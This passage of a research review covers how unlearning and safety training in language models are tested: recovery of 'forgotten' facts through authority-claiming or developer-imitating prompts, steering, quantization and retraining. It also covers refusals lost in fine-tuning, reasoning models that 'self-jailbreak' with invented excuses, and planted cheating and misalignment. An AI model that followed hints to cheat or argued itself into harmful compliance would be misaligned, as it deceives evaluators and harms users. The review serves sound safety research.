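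A second language model then rewrote the 40 questions about the two authors in eight styles. Some prompts gave the model a role, some claimed authority or imitated a developer's instructions, and others rephrased the question or presented it as a text to complete. When an attempt failed, the second model revised the prompt and tried again. A third model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success. Averaged over the eight styles, the success rate ranged from 72.8% for NPO to 84.3% for RMU.

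The elaborate prompts did only a little better than the simple ones. Prompts that claimed authority or imitated a developer succeeded 82.5% to 90% of the time, while a direct request for the full facts succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time. Part of the gap between the good TOFU scores and the high recovery rates therefore probably comes from the different scoring rather than from clever prompting.

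Some of the successes are weak evidence. In Gupta and colleagues' leading example, the model correctly gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author whose surname is Al-Kuwaiti, which anyone might guess, and in another it correctly calls an author male. Other answers are unlikely to be lucky guesses. One unlearned model reproduced word for word a long sentence about how a father's artistic skills and a mother's sociological expertise had shaped an author's style, and another named the French literary prize that an author had won. These models therefore retained some information about the two authors, but the true rate of recovery is uncertain.

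One could measure how often guessing succeeds by giving the same prompts, with repeated attempts, to a model that had learned the other 198 authors but never seen these two. Gupta and colleagues instead give a rate of 87.5% for an "unprotected" base model, which at best indicates the most that such prompts could recover. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial check. Ten ordinary models each scored 0% on 100 TOFU questions. Fully correct guesses must therefore be rare, but Gupta and colleagues also counted partial answers and allowed retries.

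The automatic judge was also unreliable. One of the researchers marked ten answers without seeing the judge's scores, and the two agreed on seven. In one case, the model said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. The judge scored this answer 0.739, far above the threshold. In another, the model answered correctly and the judge scored it 0.190, just below the threshold. The team picked the ten answers to cover a range of cases, so the agreement rate doesn't estimate the judge's accuracy, but it is a good reason to have people mark a larger random sample.

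Multiple-choice prompts had the lowest success rates, at 45% to 50% for three of the methods and 70% for RMU. At least one prompt in this group listed no options and only asked for a summary of possible answers, so the group didn't necessarily make guessing easier, and the usual 25% baseline for guessing doesn't apply.

Translation recovered far less: when Gupta and colleagues asked the same questions in seven other languages, without any strategic wording, only 33 of 1,116 answers (2.95%) counted as leaks. German had the highest rate, at 10%, and Arabic, Hindi and Japanese produced no leaks. Here they counted an answer as a leak if it shared enough wording with the correct one. Even a perfect reply in Arabic would share almost no wording with an English reference answer, so the low figure may partly reflect the scoring.

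### Keywords and indirect questions

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, devised a prompt that contains no new information. They start with the model as it was before unlearning, delete each word of a question in turn, and measure how much less likely the model's answer becomes:

contribution of a word = log probability of the answer given the full question − log probability given the question without that word

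The words with large contributions are those the original model relied on. The team then added a short phrase to the question, telling the unlearned model to focus on some of these words. Averaged over six unlearning methods, this recovered 51.2% of the supposedly forgotten answers about BBC news stories, 30.7% of those about Harry Potter, and 54.4% of those about hazardous biology.

The biology figure is the highest but also the least convincing. Those questions are multiple choice, and the procedure tries different sets of keywords on a question. A model that picked at random from four options on each of three attempts would be right at least once

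1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58%

of the time. The other two sets have open answers, such as the size of a pay rise, and luck explains much less there. A tester can limit the problem by fixing the number of attempts in advance and giving a clean model the same number.

A question can also reach a fact indirectly. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, wrote multi-hop questions, which a model can answer only by combining several pieces of information. Suppose the model should forget that a man named Louis Joseph was a French citizen. The tester asks on which continent his country of citizenship lies, without mentioning France. Qian and colleagues used six logical forms, including chains like this one, elimination of alternatives, and reasoning backward from a consequence that turned out false. They scored forgetting as

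forgetting = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before)

The results depended heavily on the form of the question. One method, task vectors, works out how extra training on the forget set would change the weights and then subtracts that change. On Llama-3.1-8B it scored 59.0% on direct questions and 63.5% on chains, but only 27.6% on questions that required backward reasoning. Testing only direct questions and chains would have made the method look much more effective than it was.

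Indirect questions did not always uncover more than direct ones. On the same model, RMU scored 22.0% on direct questions but 81.3% on elimination questions. A few scores were negative, as low as −54.8%, meaning the model answered more accurately after unlearning than before. Retained knowledge can't explain an improvement, so these questions must partly measure something else, such as a shift in which answers the model favors. The model can also guess correctly, because there are only a handful of continents and a French-sounding name suggests Europe. Indirect questions therefore need the same check against a clean model as multiple-choice ones.

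### Changing the activations or rounding the weights

A tester who has the weights can also intervene inside the model while it answers. In activation steering, the tester adds a chosen direction to the activations at some layer. Peleg and colleagues describe a version that Seyitoğlu and colleagues devised in 2024 to attack unlearned models. The tester runs a question about Harry Potter, say, then the same question with the identifying details replaced, and takes the difference:

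steering direction = activations for the original question − activations for the anonymous version

Most of what the two questions share, such as grammar and phrasing, cancels out. The remainder should represent the subject, and adding it back can restore answers that unlearning had suppressed.

Whether steering adds facts to a model depends on where the steering direction comes from. A direction computed from the unlearned model's own activations can only strengthen something already there, but one taken from the original model might add information that unlearning had removed. Behavior is harder to test this way, because steering hard enough in a "misaligned" direction might make even a harmless model misbehave. A tester should therefore steer a clean model by the same amount and check whether it also misbehaves.

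Peleg and colleagues also tested whether the directions themselves could reveal hidden knowledge without an attack. The directions from different questions about a subject tend to align when a model knows the subject and scatter when it doesn't. The amount of scatter distinguished Harry Potter from TOFU's invented authors in all ten models. In models that had undergone unlearning, more scatter was moderately correlated with less recovery through worked examples in the prompt (rank correlation −0.51 over about 45 runs). The sign of the correlation changed with the type of attack, so a tester still has to try the attacks.

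Quantization, the rounding of weights to save memory, is a cruder change that can also reverse unlearning. Suppose a weight was 0.234 before unlearning and 0.221 after. Rounded to one decimal place, both become 0.2, and the change is gone. Unlearning methods tend to make small changes to avoid damaging the rest of the model, so rounding may undo many of them at once. Rounding works the same way whatever the forget set contains, so it can't supply the missing facts. Because people routinely quantize models, they can also recover unlearned knowledge by accident.

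Qian and colleagues measured how many of the successfully forgotten answers came back after quantization. The table gives their results on direct questions for gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and PALU, which makes the model uncertain about the first words of an answer.

| Unlearning method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 85.7% | 79.7% | 77.7% |
| NPO | 82.3% | 82.1% | 86.9% |
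| RMU | 59.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| PALU | 4.0% | 51.2% | 0.0% |

Rounding will make a few wrong answers right by chance, but chance can't explain rates around 80%. Most of the answers lost to gradient ascent and NPO were evidently still in the weights. The low rates are harder to interpret, because they may mean only that a method moved the weights too far for rounding to reverse. On Llama-3.1-8B, PALU also halved the model's score on a general reasoning test, so some answers may have failed to return because the model as a whole was damaged.

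## Testing whether unlearned knowledge can be relearned

Fine-tuning can teach a model the same facts it is being tested on. To avoid this, Deeb and Roger train the unlearned model on some of the lost facts and test it on others that nobody could guess from the first group. They call the first group T (for training), the second group V (for validation), and the whole test retraining on T.

### Retraining on T, step by step

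Finding suitable facts is much of the work, because the model has to know them before unlearning and they have to be independent of one another. One of Deeb and Roger's datasets, Years, pairs 20th-century events with their dates. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help a model work out when the arcade game Pac-Man came out. Another dataset uses MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, whose subjects they sorted into ten broad categories with little in common. For a third, they kept 785 of the 3,260 questions on biology and hacking in WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, because many of its questions test a skill or rely on the same information as another question. Their fourth dataset, Random Birthdays, pairs invented people with random years of birth, which they first had to teach the model.

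They then unlearned T and V together. If a method only gives the model a general habit of withholding such facts, retraining on T should break the habit for V as well. They tried three methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. One was RMU. Another was gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set:

loss = −(loss on forget set) + α × (loss on retain set)

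A larger α protects the retained knowledge more. The third method trained the model on sentences stating each wrong answer. For all three methods, the main results come from models that lost no more than 5% of their original accuracy on the retain set, since a method can make a model forget anything by damaging its abilities in general.

Each dataset had five parts of 157 facts. Four parts made up T, 628 facts in all, and the fifth was V. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the unlearned model on T for six passes at each of several learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights). They kept the best result on V, repeated the process with a different part as V, and averaged the two. The original model went through the same retraining, which gives the divisor in their measure:

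recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after retraining

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. By this test, unlearning had hidden most of the information rather than removing it.

The original model needs retraining too, because practice can improve its score even though it has forgotten nothing. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on Llama-3.1-8B. The original model scored 64.0% on a set of hazardous biology questions, while a model that had unlearned them by gradient ascent scored 69.0% after retraining. Dividing the second score by the first would suggest that 108% of the knowledge came back.

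### Working out a recovery rate

On Years, Xiao and colleagues' original model scored 68.4%. RMU reduced this to 33.0%, and retraining raised it to 64.3%. They list the original model's accuracy without retraining, so the recovery rate is approximate:

64.3 ÷ 68.4 ≈ 94%

This formula makes no allowance for guessing. The questions have four options, so a model that had lost everything and recovered nothing would still score about 25%, for a recovery rate of 25 ÷ 68.4, or 37%. Subtracting the guesses from both figures gives a fairer number:

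(64.3 − 25) ÷ (68.4 − 25) ≈ 91%

The correction makes little difference here, but it has a larger effect at lower recovery rates. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would fall to 79% after the correction, and a rate of 50% would fall to 14%. Testers should report the accuracies as well as the recovery rate so that readers can apply the correction themselves.

Small differences between rates can be due to chance. Deeb and Roger used two validation sets of 157 questions each and estimated a margin of error of up to 5.5 percentage points for an accuracy score. Choosing the learning rate and pass with the best results on V also favors lucky runs, though the original model gets the same advantage if the tester chooses its learning rate and pass the same way.

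### Facts from pretraining and facts added later

Random Birthdays gave a different result. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, retraining on T could not recover most of the birthdays.

Deeb and Roger had first reported the opposite, that the information did come back. Their original list contained a few duplicate names with different birthdays. When a reviewer asked about duplicates, they replaced those entries and reran the experiment, and the result reversed. They don't explain how so few faulty entries could matter so much, but this is a good reason to check a dataset for duplicates before trusting a recovery result in either direction.

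Two further experiments help to show whether unlearning removed the birthdays or the test missed them. In the first, the team took a model that had never learned any of the birthdays and retrained it on T. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, not far above guessing, so studying T doesn't teach V. In the second, the team hid birthdays on purpose. They taught the model the dates by changing only the first half of its layers, until accuracy reached 98%, then unlearned them by changing only the second half. The retain set consisted of other invented people's birthdays, so the model had to withhold particular dates rather than all birthdays. Accuracy on the forgotten dates fell to 32%, and retraining brought it back to 92%. The test can therefore find hidden birthdays, at least when they are hidden in this rather artificial way. That makes it more likely that ordinary unlearning had removed most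 of the birthdays.

No experiment has settled why pretrained facts are harder to remove. One plausible reason is that a real fact appears many times in pretraining, in different wordings and alongside related facts, and the model goes on training for a long time afterwards. The model learned the birthdays through brief fine-tuning on a few sentence patterns, which may leave a shallower trace that is easier to reverse. Another possible reason is that the birthdays are random and unconnected to anything else the model knows. The Years results count somewhat against this second explanation, because the exact date of an event is also hard to work out from other knowledge, yet the model recovered those dates. Mixing invented birthdays into the pretraining text would help separate the two explanations.

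Whatever the cause, Deeb and Roger warn that tests on facts added by fine-tuning may make unlearning look more robust than it is for pretrained knowledge. TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, is such a test. Retraining on T works for separate facts but not for abilities, because an ability such as writing code can't be divided into two unrelated halves.

### Recovery from loosely related text

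Someone trying to recover forgotten knowledge may not have hundreds of the forgotten facts to train on. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested how little training data is needed. They found that forgotten material returns after fine-tuning on a small amount of text that doesn't contain it, which they call benign relearning.

In one experiment, the researchers used gradient ascent to make a small model, Phi-1.5, forget ten of the invented authors in TOFU. They then retrained it on part of the forgotten material, leaving out everything that mentioned certain book titles. When asked to continue a list of books by one of these authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After retraining on questions that named only another of his books, it correctly answered "Le Petit Sultan". In a second experiment, the researchers made Llama-2-7b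 forget the Harry Potter books, then retrained it on excerpts without any sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily" and the retrained model answered "Hermione Granger".

After light unlearning, relearning recovered the missing name or title in more than 70% of cases in both experiments. More unlearning made recovery harder. These TOFU facts came from fine-tuning, like the birthdays that Deeb and Roger could not recover, so facts added late are not always easy to remove. The difference may be partly due to the amount of unlearning and partly to the data, because TOFU has 20 linked questions about each author, while each birthday is a separate fact.

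Retraining on public information also recovered unlearned text. Hu and colleagues had a model memorize and then unlearn an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, and retrained it on general facts about the main characters that GPT-4 had written. The model then reproduced much more of the excerpt, although the retraining data contained none of its text. In a similar test on hazardous knowledge, one model's answers averaged 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 10 after gradient ascent, and retraining on general public information raised the average to 6.2. However, GPT-4 scored the answers for relevance to the question. A model can go from gibberish to a fluent, relevant answer without recovering the forgotten facts, so this result is weaker evidence than the recovery of a missing name or a word-for-word passage.

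In a more controlled experiment, the team trained Llama-2-7b to memorize lists of common first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark". They unlearned lists of men's names until the model never produced the pair, then retrained it on the original lists cut off just after "Anthony". The model began producing "Mark" again, although the retraining text did not include it. When the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, the model produced it in 8% of tests after 7 steps of retraining, 48% after 12 and 100% after 17. With three appearances the rate reached 23%, and with one it stayed at zero. Retraining recovered the pair more easily when the original training had linked the two names more strongly.

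They also varied the retraining text:

| Retraining text | How often "Anthony Mark" returned |
|---|---|
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| English women's names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| No retraining | 0% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that related text works better. Gibberish had some effect too, so a tester who wants to attribute recovery to the content of the retraining text should also run the test with meaningless text. The Japanese result is odd if recovery depends on the text's subject. The Japanese text contained the name meant to trigger recall, yet it worked no better than gibberish and less well than a list of women's names, which looked like the unlearned lists but named other people.

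### Topic or sentence form

*BLUR* (2025), an unlearning benchmark, tested retraining on text at several levels of relevance to the forgotten subject. Even barely relevant text brought back some of the original answers, but recovery seemed to increase with relevance. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) dispute the second finding in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, arguing that similar sentence form matters more than similar topic.

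Yoon and colleagues point out a flaw in *BLUR*'s comparison. Its sets of retraining text differed in size, and each model made one pass through its set, so a larger set gave a model more training steps. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so a single measurement can miss the peak. When Yoon's team gave every set the same number of steps, measured recovery after each step and took the highest value, most of the advantage of closely related text disappeared. For Harry Potter trivia, even "Lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin that printers use as filler, worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

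They then set topic against form, using TOFU. A Llama-2-7b model had to forget ten authors, and the test was whether it could give an author's full name when asked, for example, who was born in Kuwait City on a certain date. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other asked for full names in the same form as the test questions, but for different authors. To check that the sets differed as intended, the team measured how similar two sentences are by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other:

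similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer sentence)

Turning "cat" into "cart" takes one change, and the longer word has four letters, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. The set with the same form had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the set with the same topic.

Retraining on name questions about other authors recovered more of the missing names than retraining on questions about the same authors. This held for all three unlearning methods tested: gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, which trains a model to diverge from the original on the forget set and match it elsewhere. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions about the same authors recovered no names, however long the retraining lasted, while name questions about other authors recovered names within a few steps. The questions about the same authors should have had an advantage,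 because they contained the missing names. After training on "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City", the model still couldn't say who was born there, but it could after training on the names of other authors.

Yoon and colleagues argue that gradient ascent had mostly suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers ("The full name of the author is...") and had affected the names themselves less, so the names came back once retraining restored the phrasing. They also found that rewriting the forget set in many forms before unlearning prevented recovery and did less damage to the model. After 50 steps of unlearning on the rewritten questions, retraining on name questions brought nothing back. But those name questions now resembled the unlearned material less (similarity fell from 0.45 to 0.22), so a tester should also retrain such a model on text in the new forms.

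The evidence for sentence form as the cause is strong in TOFU, whose questions follow rigid patterns, and weaker elsewhere. In two of *BLUR*'s three subject areas, the sets closest in topic were also the closest in form, so either topic or form could explain those results. In the third, Harry Potter, all three sets were about equally similar to the test questions (0.177 to 0.189). That fits their nearly equal effects but doesn't show that form caused them.

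The finding helps explain why retraining on T works so well, because the facts in T and V are unrelated but the questions have the same form. Yoon and colleagues mention a case from Deeb and Roger's experiments in which training on subjects such as chemistry brought back unlearned answers about business.

### Choosing the data and settings

The retraining text can be some of the forgotten facts, other text on the same subject, unrelated text or the retain set. Independent facts from the forget set are usually best for testing whether anything remains, because they share the training history and format of the test questions. Related public text is closer to what an outsider could obtain, but the tester has to make sure it doesn't give away the answers. Feng, Xu and colleagues found in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests add substantial new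 information to the model, which casts doubt on claims that forgotten knowledge is easy to recover. For example, a model that can name a character's best friend after retraining on three chapters about him may have learned the name from those chapters.

Retraining on more data makes a test more powerful only if the extra data doesn't reveal the answers. Deeb and Roger could retrain on 628 facts because those facts were independent. A tester whose facts overlap has to use few of them or risk teaching V by accident. More training steps don't always help either. In Hu and colleagues' TOFU experiment, success fell after about 40 steps of retraining, so it is safer to test the model repeatedly during retraining than to pick a stopping point in advance, as long as every model in the comparison gets the same number of steps and measurements.

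The learning rate alone can decide the result. Deeb and Roger tried six values, from 0.0000001 to 0.0000032, each roughly double the last. They searched more widely when they tested RepNoise, a defense that adds noise to a model's internal representation of harmful material to make fine-tuning less effective. With the right settings, the protected model did as well after retraining as the original model did after the same fine-tuning. A tester who tried only one unsuitable learning rate could have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

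The result also depends on which weights the tester trains. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, which takes less compute than training all the weights. Yoon and colleagues found that LoRA brought back forgotten names faster and more effectively than full fine-tuning, even though it trains far fewer weights. LoRA is also worth including in tests because many people use it to fine-tune models.

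The format of the test questions can also change the result. Deeb and Roger unlearned facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that a method couldn't succeed just by suppressing the facts in one format. They recovered the most when they trained on the whole question and its answer rather than on the letter of the correct option. Hu and colleagues found that a model treated with RMU relearned easily when they tested it with multiple-choice questions, but they could not get it to complete sentences on the same subject, so RMU would have looked robust if they had tested only sentence completion.

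### Newer unlearning methods on the same test

Since Deeb and Roger published their results, some methods have held up much better against retraining on T. Xiao and colleagues compared a range of methods on Years and on two pruned sets of WMDP questions, one about hacking and one about biology. Most of the variation in a model's activations lies along a few directions that many texts share, called the dominant components. The rest is spread over many minor components. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the dominant components and that retraining on T often reverses more than 90% of that change, while changes to the minor components last better. Their own method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the dominant components from the calculation of the unlearning loss, which pushes training to change the minor components instead.

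They combined MCU with two existing techniques. MLP breaking disrupts the outputs of the layers thought to store facts, and collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR) filters common directions out of each weight update. They also tested sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for weights that give similar results after small changes. The table shows accuracy on V after unlearning and then after retraining. Guessing would give 25%.

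| Method | Hacking | Biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| NPO | 23.9% → 57.1% | 25.9% → 66.7% | 27.9% → 63.4% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2% → 28.5% | 25.9% → 31.4% | 26.6% → 36.9% |
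| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

NPO seems to remove knowledge thoroughly, but retraining reverses almost all of its effect. With the best combinations, accuracy stays close to guessing even after retraining. On Years, MCU's 30.9% accuracy corresponds to a recovery rate of about 45% by simple division, but only about 14% after allowing for guesses. The models in the last row also kept nearly all their general ability, scoring between 63.8% and 64.7% on MMLU compared with 65.1% for the original, whereas RMU lowered the score to 45.5% in the biology experiment. CIR accounts for most of the improvement. On hacking questions, it lowered accuracy after retraining from 55.8% to 37.2%, and adding MCU lowered it by another 5.6 points.

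Ranking methods by how far accuracy rises during retraining can mislead when the models start from different accuracies. On hacking questions, accuracy rose 17.0 points without MCU and 5.7 with it, but half of that 11.3-point difference comes from the starting accuracies and half from where the models ended up. The model without MCU started at 20.2%, below guessing, so it could gain almost five points just by no longer avoiding the right answers.

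Xiao and colleagues therefore also compared the methods at similar levels of forgetting. They saved a copy of each model after every pass of unlearning, retrained every copy on T, and compared copies that had almost the same accuracy before retraining and had lost about equally little of their ability to predict general text. Accuracy on hacking questions rose from 23.6% to 38.9% without MCU and from 23.9% to 32.6% with it. On biology questions, it rose from 23.2% to 29.6% without MCU and from 22.8% to 25.4% with it. The MCU models still relearned less, ending about six points lower on hacking and four points lower on biology. However, the copies differed in how much unlearning they had gone through. In the hacking comparison, the MCU model had gone through 208 steps and the other through 96.

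Those margins are based on few questions. The hacking set has 203 and the biology set 144, and V is a fifth of each, so a single question can move the score by about 2.4 points on hacking and 3.4 on biology. SAM's 3.1-point lead over MCU on hacking questions is therefore too small to show which works better. Xiao and colleagues also chose how many dominant components to remove partly based on accuracy after retraining, which favors their method a little. On biology, removing only two would have left accuracy at 36.7% after retraining, but removing anywhere from 4 to 32 kept it between 24.2% and 26.4%.

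Here too, a score near guessing could mean either that MCU removed the facts in V or that it hid them separately from one another, where retraining on T can't reach them. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that retraining can miss facts hidden this way. Xiao and colleagues say that the minor components hold what is specific to each example, and that this is why training on some examples doesn't restore the others. They also tried a stronger attack, in which the attacker has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce the original's activations on T. This restored a model unlearned by gradient ascent almost completely, to 58.6% on hacking and 64.7% on biology, but the MCU model reached only 28.7% and 28.0%. Since this attack also learns only from T, it could miss separately hidden facts for the same reason.

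## Testing whether suppressed behavior returns under fine-tuning

Researchers can't split a disposition into independent halves the way Deeb and Roger split lists of facts, so they usually fine-tune the corrected model and count how often the old behavior appears. Early results of this kind were about refusals. Before safety training, a model tends to answer a dangerous request like any other, and safety training suppresses that tendency. So a model that stops refusing after fine-tuning has returned to a trained-away behavior.

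### Refusals lost in ordinary fine-tuning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, which OpenAI and Meta had trained to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples badly weakened both models' refusals. More surprisingly, harmless data also weakened them. The team fine-tuned each model for one pass on Alpaca, a widely used set of everyday instructions and answers, then gave it 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected. Adding 250 to 1,000 safety examples to the harmless data helped only partly, leaving GPT-3.5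 Turbo at about 20% to 22%.

A small amount of further training can now undo a model's refusals, and *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) notes that the training data need not contain anything harmful.

Training a model to reason can have a larger effect. Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) compared open-weight models before and after developers trained them to reason on subjects such as mathematics and code. On 313 harmful requests, the starting models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time and the reasoning models 60% to 95% of the time. In 20% to 60% of the harmful cases, the chain of thought contained an excuse for complying. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. For example, when asked for a way to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model assumed that the user was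 a security professional testing the shop's defenses, though the request didn't suggest this.

The models don't seem to have copied these excuses from their training data. One of them, s1.1, was trained on only 1,000 worked problems, and Yong and Bach found none of the typical phrases, such as "maybe the user", in those problems. Reasoning training changed how readily the models refused but left their ability to recognize harm largely intact. When the researchers asked whether the same requests were safe or unsafe, the models answered correctly 95% to 99% of the time.

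Yong and Bach also retrained s1.1 from its starting point with 50 examples of safe reasoning added to the training data. The new version refused more than 95% of harmful requests and reasoned as well as before. But about 37% of its safe answers followed a chain of thought that contained an excuse, so the habit of making excuses had survived even where it no longer led to a harmful answer.

The wording of trained refusals also affects how well they last. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave three models safety training on 1,000 harmful requests and 9,000 harmless ones. Some copies learned stock refusals, such as a fixed apology, while others learned natural responses that explained what was wrong with the particular request. The team then fine-tuned every copy on 10,000 harmless instructions. The table gives the share of harmful answers before and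 after this fine-tuning.

| Model | Stock refusals | Natural responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

All three models ended up safer with natural responses than with stock refusals, but they had also started out safer. On Llama, the rate rose by 25.5 points with natural responses and 38.0 with stock refusals, so the safer behavior was more durable with natural responses. On Mistral, the rises were almost equal, and on Qwen the rate rose slightly more with natural responses (29.9 points against 25.6). Most of the advantage on those two models was there before the harmless fine-tuning began.

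A very low rate of harmful answers before fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that the rate will stay low either. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues used preference training to cut the rate in a version of Mistral to 0.06% with ordinary safe responses and 0.19% with natural ones. Fine-tuning on harmless data then raised these rates to 75.4% and 71.3%.

### Two planted faults

In the refusal experiments, developers had suppressed a tendency that models pick up from enormous amounts of text. He and his colleagues instead built two model organisms, which are models trained to have a known fault so that researchers can study it. Because they planted the faults themselves, they knew exactly which data had produced them.

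One was the model that cheated on multiple-choice questions. Its training set contained 2,000 questions, and 80% of them opened with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The hint might be a professor's supposed opinion, a piece of grading code, a line of metadata or an official-looking note. In the model answers, the reasoning began normally, mentioned the hint partway through and ended with the wrong choice. To measure the cheating, He and colleagues asked 200 new questions with and without a hint:

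cheating rate = questions that the hint flipped from right to the planted answer ÷ questions answered correctly without the hint

For the other organism, they fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on the 6,000 examples of insecure code that Betley and colleagues had used to discover emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to the eight standard open questions 29.5% of the time, without any particular cue.

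The difference limits how a developer can correct each model. The team could write examples that directly targeted the cheating model's fault, but for the insecure-code model they had to rely on 500 examples of general good conduct, written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They tried four methods on both models: fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, gradient ascent and a method of their own.

They then tested each correction with two kinds of further training, which they call reactivation. Targeted reactivation used the data that had introduced the fault. Unrelated reactivation used 6,000 solutions with reasoning, half in mathematics and half in code.

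### How PEARL trains recovery

Once ordinary reinforcement learning has mostly stopped a model from cheating, nearly all the model's attempts are honest, so it gets little practice at starting to cheat and then changing course. He et al. designed PEARL (prefix-expanded adversarial reinforcement learning) to provide that practice.

Before the correction starts, the team has the cheating model answer each training question 50 times and saves the answers that end in the planted choice. During training, the model being corrected attempts each question from a blank start and from the beginnings of two saved answers, cut off at random points. It has to continue from the cutoff, which might come just after the reasoning mentions the hint and states a plan to follow it. The model makes four attempts from each start, scoring +1 for each right answer and −1 for each planted one.

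PEARL compares each attempt only with the others from the same start:

advantage = (score − average score in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the scores in the group

Suppose one attempt in four recovers from a half-written cheating answer. The average score is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. Training makes the successful continuation more likely and the others less likely. The update uses only the words the model added, not the opening it was given.

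If all four attempts get the same score, PEARL discards the group because the model can't learn from it. This often happens when a mostly honest model starts its answers from scratch. When it continues half-written cheating answers instead, it still produces a mix of successes and failures, so training can continue.

### How far the cheating came back

On GPT-OSS-20B, all the methods in the table below cut cheating from the model organism's 70.3% to less than the original model's 26.1%. The second-to-last row is a check on PEARL and shows the result of ordinary fine-tuning on the same half-written cheating answers, each followed by a stock correction sentence and an honest solution.

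| Correction | Before reactivation | After 500 targeted examples | After 2,000 targeted examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| Fine-tuning on half-written answers | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% | not reported |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

Testing with only 500 examples would have shown little return of cheating and no clear difference between the methods. By 2,000 examples, cheating had come back strongly in every model, though least in the one corrected with PEARL. Fine-tuning on half-written answers was no more durable than ordinary fine-tuning, so the model seems to need practice continuing such answers itself, not just exposure to them.

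Some of PEARL's lead may simply come from generating more attempts. With three starts per question, it generates three times as many as the reinforcement learning in the table. When He and colleagues gave reinforcement learning eight attempts per question instead of four, it ended at "over 20%" after 2,000 targeted examples, which may not be far above PEARL's 21.8%. They ran a fully matched comparison only on the insecure-code organism, where PEARL kept a clear lead.

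The changes under unrelated training are small in absolute terms. The fine-tuned model answered about 114 of the 200 questions correctly without a hint, so 5.9% is roughly seven questions in each run. After the unrelated training, 11.1% is about twelve. Averaging over three runs makes the rise more credible than a single run would, but the difference is still only a few questions. PEARL's rate also about doubled, so it did no better in proportion.

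PEARL did not outperform fine-tuning on the smaller Qwen3-4B. The two methods were level at about 7.5% after 500 targeted examples, but fine-tuning held up better after 2,000. He and colleagues attribute this to the nature of the fault, since a developer who knows the cue can write corrections that target it directly. The most durable method for one model or fault may not be the most durable for another.

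### How far the insecure-code misbehavior came back

The second organism's misbehavior returned more slowly. The table shows the share of misaligned answers after further training on insecure code. It includes the original GPT-OSS-20B, which had not been trained on that data before. The 18,000 examples are three passes through the same 6,000. Both reinforcement methods began with a short round of fine-tuning.

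| Model | No further training | 2,000 examples | 6,000 examples | 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 26.5% |
| Corrected by fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
| Corrected by reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
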